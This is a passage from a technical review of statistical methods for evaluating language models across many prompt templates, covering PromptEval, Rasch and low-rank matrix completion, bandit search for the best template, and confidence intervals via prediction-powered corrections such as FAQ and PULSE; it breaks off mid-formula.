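Polo and colleagues compared this with TRIPLE, an earlier method that uses the same kind of elimination but predicts a template's performance with an ordinary regression or a small neural network. They measured regret, the true score of the best template minus the true score of the chosen one. PromptEval had somewhat lower regret than TRIPLE on all three benchmarks when both used the same covariates. Regret, unlike the Wasserstein-1 distance, depends on which template gets which score, so a shared guess would do no better than picking at random.

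A method can have low regret without finding the best template, because the top templates may be nearly tied. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* reports that the top-ranked prompt often changes with the evaluation conditions.

### An outside test

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide the closest thing to an independent check in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. They used PromptEval's Rasch version as a baseline for their method, SIREN, which estimates how well a system will perform after someone has tuned its prompt. For each of 11 open models, the automatic tool DSPy produced a shortlist of prompts for the math questions in MMLU-Pro. Zhang and colleagues then gave PromptEval between 5% and 100% of the cells in the grid and took its highest estimated score.

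They compared that score with a reference value, the expected score of a rule that picks a prompt from the shortlist at random, with higher weights for prompts that score better. Their weights depend so little on the scores that this reference is close to the plain average of the shortlist. PromptEval's maximum should therefore be above it, even with no estimation error. With 100% of the cells there is nothing to estimate, so subtracting that row from the others isolates the error from the missing cells:

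| Share of cells | Difference from the reference | Difference from the full-grid maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −8.8 to −8.2 | about −10 |
| 10% | −5.2 to −4.6 | about −6 |
| 20% | +1.5 to +1.9 | less than +0.5 |
| 100% | +1.3 to +1.5 | 0 |

These figures are averages over the 11 models, in points, and the ranges cover four tuning budgets. PromptEval estimated the best score almost perfectly on average from 20% of the cells, but its estimates from 5% were far too low. For Qwen2-7B at the smallest tuning budget, the best score on the full grid was 26.5%, but PromptEval estimated 15.7% from 5% of the cells and 19.4% from 10%.

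Zhang and colleagues attribute the low estimates to shrinkage, in which a conservative fit pulls scores toward their average. But shrinkage would leave the highest score at or above that average, and here it was about 8 points below. Something else must have lowered the estimates for the whole shortlist.

One possible cause is that many items had no observed cells. With a shortlist of ten prompts, for example, sampling 5% of the grid gives an average of half a cell per item, so at least half of the items would have none. If the fit gives those items a typical difficulty, the predictions can be badly off. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of success on 30% of the items and a 2% chance on the rest. Its average score is about 25%, but an item with the average log-odds has only a 9% chance of success, so the estimates would be too low. For a model that scores well above 50%, the same mistake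 would make them too high. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

If this is right, the share of the grid evaluated is a poor guide to how many cells are enough. Five percent of a grid with 100 templates gives every item five cells, whereas 5% of a grid with a short list of prompts leaves many items unseen. The comparison is also a hard test for PromptEval, because it used no template covariates and required estimating the maximum, the most extreme quantile. It shows that the Rasch version can be wrong by 10 points when the data are sparse, but it doesn't refute the 2024 results.

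*N²-Bench* (Chin, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2025) reused the MMLU data to test nearest-neighbor methods that use results from other models and subjects, but it didn't retest PromptEval.

### Templates for a judge

Many evaluators use a language model to grade another model's answers, and the wording of the judge's instructions can affect the grades. Polo and colleagues applied PromptEval to this problem with AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 open-ended instructions. They wrote 100 templates for the judge, GPT-4o-mini, and had it grade four models of similar ability. They varied only the judge's template, not the prompts given to the four models.

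The full grid for one evaluated model has 80,500 cells. PromptEval estimated the distribution of scores from 1,600 of them, about 2%, much more accurately than plain averages did. AlpacaEval's grades lie between 0 and 1, so Polo and colleagues rounded them to 0 or 1 to fit PromptEval. They measured the errors against the original grades.

Some templates raised the judge's scores for all four models, and others lowered them. The shifts differed enough between models to change their ranking under 36% of the templates. Polo and colleagues deliberately chose closely matched models, so this figure would probably be lower for less closely matched ones.

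*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) confirms that judges are sensitive to wording. It tested five judge models on 12 datasets, with five wordings of each grading prompt, and measured agreement with Fleiss' κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.89 when the same prompt was repeated. Across the five wordings, it averaged 0.69 for judging whether an answer follows from the evidence, 0.47 for whether it is correct, and 0.26 to 0.39 for qualities of a dialogue such as being interesting or specific. In some settings, changing the wording reversed the ranking of the evaluated models.

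Subasic and colleagues also checked whether judge prompts with similar embeddings produced similar grades, and found almost no relationship (a correlation of −0.11). This is a reason for caution about methods like PromptEval that use embeddings to predict a template's performance. But all the prompts were close paraphrases, with average similarities between 0.92 and 0.95, and a wider range of templates might show a stronger relationship.

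For grades on a scale, an IRT model with several levels avoids the rounding. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses one called the graded response model, in which the chance that judge prompt p gives answer j a grade of at least k is

P(Yₚⱼ ≥ k) = σ(αₚ(θⱼ − βₚₖ))

θⱼ is the quality of answer j, βₚₖ is how good an answer must be to have an even chance of grade k or higher under prompt p, and αₚ is how sharply prompt p separates good answers from bad ones. In the Rasch model, prompts differ only in how strict they are on every answer, whereas in this model some prompts can also be less sensitive to quality. The paper uses this model to diagnose unreliable judges rather than to reduce the number of runs.

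### Can results from older models help?

Complete grids for older models could help with estimates for a new one when the templates prompt a judge, because the judge stays the same whichever model it is grading. In an ordinary benchmark, the templates prompt the new model itself, which may respond to them differently than the older models did.

On MMLU, the models mostly disagreed about which templates were good. Polo and colleagues ranked the 100 templates by score for each model and computed Kendall's W within each subject. The highest value for any subject was around 0.25, which for 15 models corresponds to an average rank correlation of only about 0.2 between pairs of models. Most subjects had lower values. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) similarly describes template selection as brittle and dependent on the model.

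Even for a single model, a template that worked well in one subject often did worse in another. Gemma-7B-it was the most consistent, with a Kendall's W of 0.45 across the 57 subjects. The template that worked best for it had commas between almost all the words. Kendall's W was 0.10 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 0.06 for Flan-T5-XXL, which is close to no agreement.

The effects of small formatting changes were also hard to predict. Polo and colleagues counted how many formatting features differed between each pair of MMLU templates, then tested whether templates with fewer differences had more similar scores for three models. They found no significant correlation, although two of the models showed hints of one. This makes it less likely that formatting features can predict much about an individual template.

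The main evidence that older results can help is that the fine-tuned embeddings improved some estimates for models outside their training data. But Polo and colleagues split the models at random, and the pool contained several closely related models, including three versions of Llama 3. The test therefore doesn't show that the embeddings would still help with a model from a later generation.

Older results are probably more useful for estimating item difficulty, as in tinyBenchmarks. An evaluator could put those difficulties into PromptEval and estimate only the template levels. This would help less if different items are hard for the new model, and it wouldn't remove the noise in the template levels.

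## What does matrix completion do differently?

PromptEval assumes that templates and items combine in one fixed way, given by the Rasch formula. Matrix completion makes the looser assumption that a few patterns account for most of a table, and estimates those patterns from the cells the evaluator has run. Recommender systems have long used the same idea to predict someone's rating of a film from their other ratings and other people's.

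### Low rank in a small table

Suppose three templates have these chances of success on four items:

| Template | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| B | 72% | 48% | 32% | 16% |
| C | 45% | 30% | 20% | 10% |

Row B is 0.8 times row A, and row C is half of row A. Because every row is a multiple of row A, the table has rank 1. Each chance is the product uᵢvⱼ of a number uᵢ for the template and a number vⱼ for the item.

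If we could see exact chances and knew that the table had rank 1, we would need only six of the twelve cells, such as row A and the first column. C's chance on item 1 is half of A's, so its chance on item 4 must be half of A's 20%, or 10%. In general, a rank-1 table with m rows and n columns takes m + n − 1 cells. It has m + n factors, but doubling every u and halving every v leaves the table unchanged, so we can choose one factor arbitrarily.

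As with the Rasch model, the observed cells must also connect the whole table. Six cells are not enough if two of them pair A with items 1 and 2 and the other four pair B and C with items 3 and 4. Here the linking cells must be above zero too, because a zero gives no usable ratio.

In a real grid, the evaluator sees only a 1 or a 0 in each tested cell, not the underlying chance, such as 72%. The evaluator therefore has to estimate the patterns by fitting a statistical model to noisy results, which takes far more than m + n − 1 cells.

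### Fitting the patterns

For rank r, each template gets a list of r numbers, uᵢ, and each item gets a list vⱼ of the same length. The prediction for a cell is the sum of the products, uᵢ·vⱼ. Stacking the lists into two matrices gives the usual notation, S ≈ UVᵀ. The fit minimizes the squared error over the observed cells:

Σ (Yᵢⱼ − uᵢ·vⱼ)²

Finding U and V together is difficult, but finding one when the other is fixed is ordinary linear regression. Alternating least squares takes advantage of this:

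1. Start with random numbers for the items.
2. Hold them fixed and find the best numbers for each template. With rank 1, the answer is uᵢ = Σ Yᵢⱼvⱼ / Σ vⱼ², summed over the template's observed items.
3. Hold the templates fixed and do the same for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the predictions stop changing.

The items in the table above have v equal to 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. If a new template succeeds on items 1 and 2 and fails on item 4, its u is (0.9 + 0.6)/(0.81 + 0.36 + 0.04), or about 1.24. Its predicted chance of success on item 1 is 1.24 × 0.9, or 112%. Minimizing squared error doesn't keep predictions between 0 and 1, so the evaluator may have to clip them.

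Sparse data can cause much worse predictions. Suppose template A succeeds on item 2, while template B succeeds on item 1 and fails on item 2. With u = 10 for A, u = 0.1 for B, v = 10 for item 1 and v = 0.1 for item 2, a rank-1 table matches all three results to within 0.01. Its prediction for A on item 1 is 10 × 10 = 100, a success rate of 10,000%. The usual remedy is to penalize large factors, much like the penalty that keeps Rasch difficulties finite. SoftImpute, one of the standard methods that Chin and colleagues tested, uses such a penalty and shrinks weak patterns to zero.

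### Comparison with the Rasch model

The Rasch model is also a low-rank model, but of the log-odds. Its table of log-odds has entries θᵢ − βⱼ, which can be written as a sum of two products, θᵢ × 1 + 1 × (−βⱼ), so the table has rank at most 2. The two-parameter model (2PL), which multiplies θᵢ − βⱼ by a discrimination αⱼ for each item, also has rank at most 2. It lets the gap between two templates be wider on some items than on others, but if the discriminations are all positive, the template with the higher θᵢ is better on every item.

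A rank-1 table of chances doesn't allow a reversal either. It differs from the Rasch model mainly on easy items. In the Rasch model, lowering a template's log-odds by 0.5 changes chances of 98%, 50% and 10% to 97%, 38% and 6%. In the rank-1 table, lowering its u by 20% changes them to 78%, 40% and 8%. A 20-point drop on an item that the language model almost always gets right seems less plausible than a 1-point drop, so the Rasch model probably suits grids with many easy items better.

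Higher ranks do allow reversals. Here is a table with rank 2, in which the first two items test recall and the others require a calculation:

| Template | Recall 1 | Recall 2 | Calculation 1 | Calculation 2 | Template score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 70% | 70% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| E | 90% | 90% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| F | 50% | 50% | 70% | 70% | 60% |

Row E is row D plus a second pattern, which adds 20 points on recall and subtracts 20 on calculation. Row F is row D minus that pattern. The Rasch model can't represent this table, because E scores higher than F on recall but lower on calculation. More generally, Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues (2026) note in *CollabEval* that a valid IRT model implies a table of log-odds with very low rank, but many low-rank tables fit no such model.

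All three templates have the same score, so a Rasch fit could still get the scores right. But the interaction matters when each template has only a few cells. If seven of E's ten items are recall questions, we should expect a plain average of 72%. A rank-2 fit could correct for that imbalance, but only with enough data to estimate the second pattern.

### Searching for the best template

Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2024), in *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, applied low-rank factorization to grids of prompts to find the best row on a fixed budget. They treated the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler deciding which slot machine to play next.

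Their simpler algorithm, UCB-E, uses no factorization. It gives each template an optimistic score, its average so far plus a bonus of √(a/nᵢ), where nᵢ is its number of observed cells and a is a setting they fixed at 1. The bonus is 32 points after 10 cells and 10 after 100. The algorithm repeatedly picks the template with the highest score and runs it on random new items. Bad templates soon score too low to be picked again, so most of the budget goes to templates that could still be the best.

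UCB-E-LRF adds the low-rank factorization:

1. Run a random 5% of the grid as a warm-up.
2. Fit 64 factorizations, each with some of the observed results left out at random.
3. Estimate each template's score by keeping the real results and filling in the other cells with the average prediction of the 64 fits.
4. For each cell that hasn't run, take the standard deviation of the 64 predictions as its uncertainty.
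5. Add five times the uncertainties to the predictions and average over the row to get an optimistic score. Pick the template with the highest one.
6. Run that template on the items where its predictions are most uncertain, then return to step 2.

Step 3 has the same form as PromptEval's estimate, but the predictions come from a different model. The standard deviation in step 4 reflects how much the fits vary when some data are missing. If the true table has interactions and every fit has rank 1, the 64 predictions can all be wrong even when they agree closely.

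Two of the six datasets were grids of templates for a single model. GPT-4 wrote the prompts for both:

| | GSM8K | PIQA |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | School mathematics | Physical common sense |
| Model | Mistral-7B | Tulu-7B |
| Templates × items | 205 × 784 | 177 × 1,546 |
| Cells in the full grid | 160,720 | 273,642 |
| Cells in the 5% warm-up | about 8,000 | about 13,700 |
| Warm-up cells per template | 39 | 77 |

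The other four datasets compared different models or sampling settings. Zhou and colleagues ran each algorithm 50 times per dataset and counted how often it picked a winner. They accepted near-ties, such as any template within 1 point of the best or one that a statistical test couldn't distinguish from the best.

Their main result is that 5% to 15% of the usual evaluations are enough. The prompt grids were the hardest cases, because many templates scored almost as well as the best one. On the GSM8K prompts, the hardest dataset, success in all 50 trials took more than 20% of the grid, or over 32,000 cells. The easiest dataset took just under 5%. Even on GSM8K, the method greatly reduces the computation, since the full grid took 78 GPU-hours to run and the fitting takes only minutes.

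On both prompt grids, UCB-E-LRF needed fewer evaluations than UCB-E, by about 10% of the grid. When the best row was far ahead of the others, as on AlpacaEval, plain UCB-E was slightly better.

Zhou and colleagues also prove a lower bound on UCB-E's chance of success:

1 − 2Tm exp(−(T − m)/(18H₁))

Here T is the budget, m is the number of templates, and H₁ is the sum of 1/gap² over all templates except the best, where a template's gap is how far its score falls below the best score. H₁ is 107,445 for the GSM8K prompts. Even when T covers the whole grid, the result is a large negative number, as it is on the other five datasets, so the support for the method comes from the experiments.

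### How much did the factorization contribute?

Most of the reduction in evaluations seems to come from choosing cells adaptively. On AlpacaEval, excluding the model that also served as the judge, both adaptive algorithms needed about 8% of the table. The three baselines needed 80% to 90%, including one that fitted the same kind of factorization to randomly chosen cells. Zhou and colleagues also tried a version of UCB-E-LRF that used the factorization only to estimate scores and picked items at random. It did clearly worse than the full version on the GSM8K prompts, so knowing which cells were uncertain was an important part of the gain.

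They used rank 1 throughout. When they tested ranks 1, 2 and 5, rank 1 was consistently the best, which they explain by saying that higher ranks need more data to avoid overfitting. They also computed the singular values of each complete table, which measure the strength of its patterns in descending order. The second singular value was 16% of the first for the GSM8K prompts and 9% for the PIQA prompts, compared with 20% to 37% for the tables with different models.

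These ratios are weaker evidence than they look. If all 205 templates had the same chance of success on any given item, the table of chances would have rank 1, with item difficulty as its only pattern. A dominant first pattern can therefore appear even when the factorization captures no differences between templates. Each later pattern is weak, but the GSM8K grid can have 204 of them. The second, third and fourth are almost equally strong (16%, 16% and 15%), so no single interaction stands out. Zhou and colleagues' principal component analysis also found a first component much larger than the rest, and it is better evidence because this technique normally subtracts each item's average first.

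### Why finding the best row is a different problem

Estimating the whole distribution of template scores requires a reasonably accurate estimate for every row. An algorithm that searches for the best template leaves most rows poorly measured by design. On the GSM8K prompts, a template that scores poorly in the warm-up may get no evaluations beyond its first 39 or so cells, and the standard error of a plain average over 39 cells is 7 or 8 points.

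Adaptive sampling also biases those averages downward. A template that scores low at first by chance gets no more cells, so its average stays too low, while one that scores high at first by chance gets more cells, and its average falls toward its true value. An evaluator who used the leftover results to estimate the 5% quantile would tend to underestimate it.

Zhou and colleagues report that their algorithms also ranked the top ten rows well, but they leave a full ranking to future work and expect it to save less. Because the aims and budgets differ, their 85% to 95% can't be compared directly with PromptEval's 98% on MMLU. PromptEval's largest test budget, 1,600 cells, would cover 1% of the GSM8K grid, which is a fifth of what the warm-up alone uses.

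### Nearest neighbors for whole distributions

The Python package N², by Chin and colleagues, can fill in a whole distribution at once. In their test on the PromptEval data, the table has 15 rows for the models and 57 columns for the MMLU subjects. Each entry is a list of 100 results, one per template. If a model's entry for chemistry is missing, N² estimates it in three steps:

1. Compare the model with every other model on the subjects where both have entries. The distance between two models is the average distance between their distributions.
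2. Keep the models within a chosen distance, and call them neighbors.
3. Average the neighbors' distributions for chemistry.

There are two ways to average the neighbors' scores. Suppose one neighbor has template scores of 60%, 70% and 80%, and the other has 70%, 80% and 90%. The Wasserstein version averages the lowest scores together, then the middle ones, then the highest, which gives 65%, 75% and 85%. The kernel version pools all six scores, giving a range of 60% to 90%. Pooling can exaggerate the spread when the neighbors differ in overall ability, but it can preserve a distribution with two peaks. The package can also use similar subjects as neighbors instead of similar models.

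Chin and colleagues kept each entry with a probability of 30%, 50% or 70% and estimated the missing ones. They measured error with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest difference between the true and estimated shares of results below any value. The error fell as they kept more entries, and they conclude that the method can recover the distributions with 30% of the entries missing.

This takes far more evaluations than PromptEval. Every retained entry contained the results of all 100 templates on all items of the subject. For 15 models, 30% of the data is about 6.3 million cells, while two single-prompt evaluations per model would be 420,000. The estimated distribution also doesn't show which template produced which score.

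An evaluator could combine the two methods by estimating some entries with PromptEval and using neighbors for the rest, although errors in the first step would carry over into the second. Chin and colleagues didn't test this combination.

### When low rank helps most

Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026), in *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion*, give the clearest measurement of how much assuming low rank helps with different amounts of data. They study human votes from the website Arena, where users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Each model has a latent score in each category of task, such as mathematics or creative writing. The chance that model a beats model b in category t is σ(Tₐₜ − T_bt), which is the Rasch formula with the rival's score in place of an item's difficulty. A tensor is a table with any number of dimensions, so the same theory would also cover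 a table of models by categories by languages.

The Arena table was an ordinary matrix, with 30 models and 10 categories. Li and colleagues first fitted each category separately to all 81,150 votes. Three patterns accounted for about 95% of the resulting table, measured by its sum of squares. They then drew smaller samples of votes and compared separate fits with a rank-3 estimator:

| Share of votes | Votes | Typical error, separate fits | Typical error, rank 3 | Ratio |
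|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16,230 | 0.160 | 0.129 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 8,115 | 0.298 | 0.203 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 4,058 | 0.379 | 0.252 | 1.5 |
| 2% | 1,623 | 2.245 | 0.408 | 5.5 |

The errors are standard deviations over repeated samples, averaged over several target quantities. Sharing patterns across categories helped most when votes were scarce.

This may seem to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that scarce data favor rank 1. The explanation is probably the shape of the tables. A table with m rows, n columns and rank r has r(m + n − r) free numbers. Arena has only ten columns, and rank 3 takes about 108 numbers there, so even the smallest sample has 15 votes for each number. A grid of templates has hundreds of items, and every extra pattern adds a number for each of them:

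| Grid | Observed cells | Cells per free number, rank 1 | Cells per free number, rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates × 500 items | 1,000 (2%) | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K prompts, 205 × 784 | 8,036 (5%) | 8.1 | 4.1 |

With only 2% of the smaller grid evaluated, a rank-2 fit would have more free parameters than data points. The Arena result is encouraging about low rank in general, but its rows are models and its columns are broad categories, so we can infer little from it about how many patterns a grid of templates has.

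### Which method suits which evaluation?

Nobody appears to have run PromptEval and low-rank factorization on the same grid of templates, so any advice has to rest partly on arithmetic.

With five templates and a budget of 1,000 cells, the evaluator doesn't need a model. They can run all five templates on the same 200 items, so differences in item difficulty cancel, and each plain average has a standard error of about 3 points.

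With 100 templates and a few percent of the grid evaluated, the Rasch model with template covariates is the safer choice. On our example grid, a rank-1 factorization has 599 free parameters, as many as the plain Rasch model, and its shape is less plausible for easy items. Covariates can greatly reduce the Rasch model's parameter count. The factorization that Zhou and colleagues used has no covariates, although Fisch and colleagues note that matrix completion could include them.

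Strong interactions favor a higher rank, but only with many more evaluations. A rank-2 fit on our example grid would need about 9,600 cells, or 19% of the grid, to match the eight cells per free number that Zhou and colleagues had after their warm-up. Even that may not be enough, since rank 2 did worse than rank 1 in their tests. If the evaluator knows which items are likely to behave differently, they can instead give every template the same number of each kind, which takes fewer evaluations. For template E in the example above, using five recall and five calculation items instead of ten random ones would reduce the standard error of its plain average from 15.5 to 12.2 points.

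An evaluator who only needs to find a good template should choose cells adaptively. UCB-E is simpler and works well when a few templates score far above the rest. UCB-E-LRF is worth the extra complexity when many templates are nearly tied and the budget is well above what the warm-up uses.

Results from other models make higher ranks more practical, because they can supply the item patterns in advance. Fisch and colleagues tested this with models as rows, using older models with many results to predict the missing results of new ones. On average over five benchmarks, their method needed about 45% of the items to match the precision of a plain average over 60%. *CollabEval* estimates the average of each new row, so its reduction of a quarter is a more realistic guide to that task than the reductions from searching for the best row. Randomly chosen older models helped most, and the lowest-scoring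 ones helped least. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) similarly uses a pretrained network to fill in a new model's missing scores in a table of models by benchmarks, without retraining.

Patterns learned from other models are less certain to help with templates. One model may outscore another because it knows more chemistry, whereas a template may lower a model's score by leading it to answer too early, so the items that separate strong models from weak ones may not separate good templates from bad ones. An evaluator with complete grids for a few earlier models could check this by hiding most of one grid and testing whether the others improve the estimates of the hidden entries.

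## Can the estimates be given valid confidence intervals?

PromptEval and low-rank factorization return a single number for each template score, and an evaluator who reports it will usually want a confidence interval around it. An interval's coverage is the share of repetitions of the whole procedure in which it contains the true value. A 95% interval is valid if its coverage is at least 95%. Here the true value is an average over the complete grid, and the repetitions differ in which cells the evaluator runs.

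### Why the fitted model can't supply the interval

When 1,000 cells are evaluated in our grid of 100 templates and 500 items, predictions make up 98% of each PromptEval score. If the predictions are 3 points too high on average, the score is also about 3 points too high. Such errors may explain why PromptEval's estimates fell about 10 points short in Zhang and colleagues' sparsest test.

A common way to get an interval is to refit the model on many random resamples of the data and measure how much the estimates vary. This captures sampling error but misses any error in the model's formula, because every refit uses the same one. If the formula is wrong, the estimates can be close together and all be 3 points too high. The intervals that Chen and colleagues derived for the Rasch model also assume that the model is correct. So does PromptEval's consistency theorem, and it gives no error sizes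 for a finite grid.

### Correcting the predictions with their own errors

The evaluator can measure the bias instead of assuming that there is none. They draw some cells at random, compare the predictions with the real results, and add the average error to the average prediction. If some cells are more likely to be drawn than others, each error needs a weight:

estimate = (1/N) Σ p̂ᶜ + (1/n) Σ (Yᶜ − p̂ᶜ)/(N qᶜ)

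The first sum runs over all N cells in the grid and the second over the n cells drawn. For cell c, p̂ᶜ is the prediction, Yᶜ is the result, and qᶜ is the chance of drawing that cell on a given draw. When all cells are equally likely to be drawn, N qᶜ is 1 and the second term is the plain average error. Statisticians call versions of this method augmented inverse probability weighting and prediction-powered inference.

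A grid with four cells shows why the correction works even when the predictions are poor. Suppose a model predicts 0.9 for every cell, but only half of the cells are successes. The evaluator also draws successes four times as often as failures:

| Cell | Result | Prediction | Error | Chance of drawing it | Correction if drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | +0.1 | 40% | +0.06 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 10% | −2.25 |
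| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | +0.1 | 40% | +0.06 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 10% | −2.25 |

The corrections average −0.4 when each draw is counted according to its probability, which brings the estimate from 0.9 to the true score of 0.5. If the errors were not weighted, they would average only −0.1 and the estimate would be 0.8. A single draw gives a useless estimate (0.96 or −1.35), but the average over many draws approaches 0.5.

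The same cancellation happens in any grid. Cell c is drawn with probability qᶜ and contributes its error divided by N qᶜ when drawn, so on average it contributes its error divided by N. These average contributions sum to the average error of the predictions over all cells. The estimate is therefore unbiased however bad the predictions are, as long as every cell has some chance of being drawn and each prediction is made before its cell's result is known.

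For PromptEval, it matters a great deal when the predictions are made. The average error of an unpenalized Rasch fit is always zero on the cells used to fit it, so a correction based on those cells would do nothing. The evaluator could instead fit the model on some cells and draw new ones for the correction, or draw cells one at a time and predict each from the earlier results.

PromptEval's balanced sampling doesn't suit the correction either, because at each step most cells have no chance of being drawn. An evaluator could use balanced sampling to choose the cells for fitting the model and draw the cells for the correction uniformly at random.

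Now suppose we already have predictions for all 50,000 cells of our grid, perhaps from an earlier model's results, and they average 0.70. We run 1,000 cells drawn uniformly at random. The errors (actual score minus prediction) average −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.40. The corrected estimate is 0.70 − 0.02 = 0.68. Its standard error is 0.40/√1,000, or about 0.013, so the 95% interval is 0.68 ± 0.025.

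A plain average of the same 1,000 results would have an interval of about ± 0.029, because single results vary more than the prediction errors do (standard deviations of 0.47 and 0.40). A plain average would need about 1,360 cells to match the corrected estimate. The reduction in cells is modest, but the corrected interval is valid even if the model is wrong. If the predictions were all the same number, the estimate would reduce to the plain average. If they were worse than a constant guess, the interval would be wider than ± 0.029 but still valid.

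### A hundred template scores instead of one average

The correction also works for a single row, but each template in our example has only ten evaluated cells. Its standard error is 0.40/√10, or about 0.13, which gives an interval of roughly ± 25 points. The true template scores have a standard deviation of only 3 points. To get an interval of ± 3 points for one template, we would have to run it on about 290 of the 500 items.

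Even ± 25 points is optimistic, because the usual formula is unreliable with so few results. If a template succeeds on all ten of its items, a plain average has an estimated standard error of zero, and the interval shrinks to a point. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tested 95% intervals on samples of 15 binary results. The standard t interval contained the true value only 72% of the time in one set of tests and 86% of the time on real evaluation data. The Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, contained it 96% of the time in both. For a template with 7 successes on 10 items, the Wilson interval runs from 40% to 89%. This method requires every result to be 0 or 1, so it can't be applied directly to prediction errors.

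Correcting every row separately also brings back the noise that PromptEval removes by pooling. The corrected scores would have a standard deviation of about 13 points, so if the true scores follow a bell curve around 70%, the estimated 5% quantile would be about 49% instead of 65%.

We could try to subtract the noise and estimate only the real variation between templates. The true variance is 9 (3 points squared), but the variance of the corrected scores is about 169, with a standard error of about 24. The data would be compatible with anything from no variation between templates to a standard deviation of about 7 points.

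In principle, a quantile can be given a valid interval. If every template's score lies within its own interval, the fifth-lowest score lies between the fifth-lowest lower bound and the fifth-lowest upper bound. But for all 100 intervals to contain their scores at once with 95% confidence, each must be much wider, about ±44 points.

Averages over groups of templates are more practical. For example, if half of the templates contain a colon, the confidence interval for the difference between the two halves' averages is about ±5 points.

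Evaluators who have to choose a single template can take the uncertainty into account. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* tested a rule that picks the prompt with the highest lower confidence bound rather than the highest average. This made the choice more stable when scores were noisy. But if all templates have the same number of cells and similar variances, the rule picks the same template as ranking by average.

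### Factorized Active Querying

How much a correction narrows the interval depends on how good the predictions are and which cells the evaluator draws. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, tried to improve both. Their method, Factorized Active Querying (FAQ), estimates one new model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions, using the results of older models:

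1. Fit a low-rank model of the log-odds to the older models' results. This gives every question a list of numbers, which then stays fixed.
2. Start the new model with the older models' average list.
3. Draw a question at random, with higher chances for questions whose results are hard to predict or would reveal the most about the new model.
4. Run the question, and record the average prediction plus the weighted error.
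5. Update the new model's list and its predictions, and return to step 3.
6. When the budget runs out, average the recorded estimates and compute the interval from how much they vary.

Each prediction uses only earlier results, so the final estimate is unbiased for any budget. The confidence interval is only approximately valid because it relies on the average following a bell curve, which requires enough draws.

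Drawing unpredictable questions more often reduces the number of evaluations needed, because the predictions for the others already have small errors. If the predicted chances pⱼ were exactly right, the best sampling probabilities would be proportional to √(pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)). A question with a 50% chance of success would be drawn 3.6 times as often as one with a 98% chance. FAQ also gives every question a minimum chance of being drawn, because errors on rarely drawn questions get very large weights. At the default setting, no error is multiplied by more than 20.

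Wu and colleagues tested FAQ on public results for about 4,400 models. They used the older half as history and evaluated each newer model in 100 random runs. The two question sets were MMLU-Pro, with about 12,000 questions, and a combination of five benchmarks, with about 9,600. The budgets ranged from 2.5% to 25% of the questions.

With complete results for the older models, FAQ's intervals were as narrow as those from uniform sampling with four to five times as many questions. On MMLU-Pro, for example, 1,500 questions gave intervals as narrow as uniform sampling gave with about 7,500. Compared with the best alternative method, which Wu and colleagues chose for each setting after seeing the results, the gain was a factor of 1.8 to 2.4. Coverage stayed close to 95%, falling short by less than 1 percentage point at the smallest budgets.

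The most useful test compared models that the history predicted well with models that it predicted badly. On the combined benchmarks, using 7.5% of the questions, the gain over uniform sampling was 5.4-fold for the best-predicted quarter of the models and 2.6-fold for the worst-predicted quarter. Coverage was between 94.6% and 94.9% in every quarter. Bad predictions therefore made the intervals wider but not invalid, which agrees with the theory.

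The gain depends heavily on the history. It shrank to a small advantage when Wu and colleagues kept only 0.1% of the older results. When they had no history for a benchmark and instead transferred patterns from MMLU-Pro using question embeddings, the gain was at most 1.3-fold. They say that without useful side information, FAQ can't be expected to beat uniform sampling. Tuning FAQ's settings also requires extra runs on other models, although an organization that evaluates many models can spread those runs over many evaluations.

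FAQ can draw the same question more than once. When Wu and colleagues excluded questions already drawn but kept the same formulas, coverage fell well below 95% at moderate and large budgets, because the formulas no longer used the true sampling probabilities. They also tried a simple interval that doesn't rely on the bell curve. With 1,200 questions it was ± 157 points, wider than the whole range of possible scores.

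### PULSE

An evaluator comparing many rows can avoid repeated draws and get a guarantee for a finite number of cells by using PULSE, an algorithm for finding the best of many models (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026, *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*). PULSE chooses models the same way as UCB-E, the bandit algorithm that Zhou and colleagues used, but estimates their scores with corrected predictions.

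Each time PULSE picks a model, it runs a new question and estimates the model's success rate. It adds the results it already had, the predictions for the questions it had not yet run, and the new question's prediction error multiplied by the number of those questions, then divides by the total number of questions. Suppose a model has succeeded on 70 of 100 questions, and the predictions for the other 400 add up to 280. PULSE predicts a 60% chance of success on the next question, and the model fails. The estimate is (70 + 280 − 0.6 × 400)/500 = 22%. If the model had succeeded, the estimate would have been (70 + 280 + 0.4 × 400)/500 = 102%. Because single estimates are so noisy, PULSE averages them over all the times it has picked the model.

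PULSE also multiplies the predictions by a number λ between 0 and 1, which it sets using earlier results. With λ = 0, it ignores the predictions. The ideal value is the covariance between results and predictions divided by the variance of the predictions, so useless predictions should get a λ near zero. Tolochinsky and colleagues argue that with the ideal λ, the interval is no wider than one computed without predictions. But their proof compares the randomness of only the latest draw with that of a whole sample, so it doesn't establish the claim for the full average.

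The interval itself comes from Freedman's inequality, which limits how far a sum of unpredictable steps can drift. After K single-question steps on n questions, the chance that the estimate is wrong by ε or more is at most

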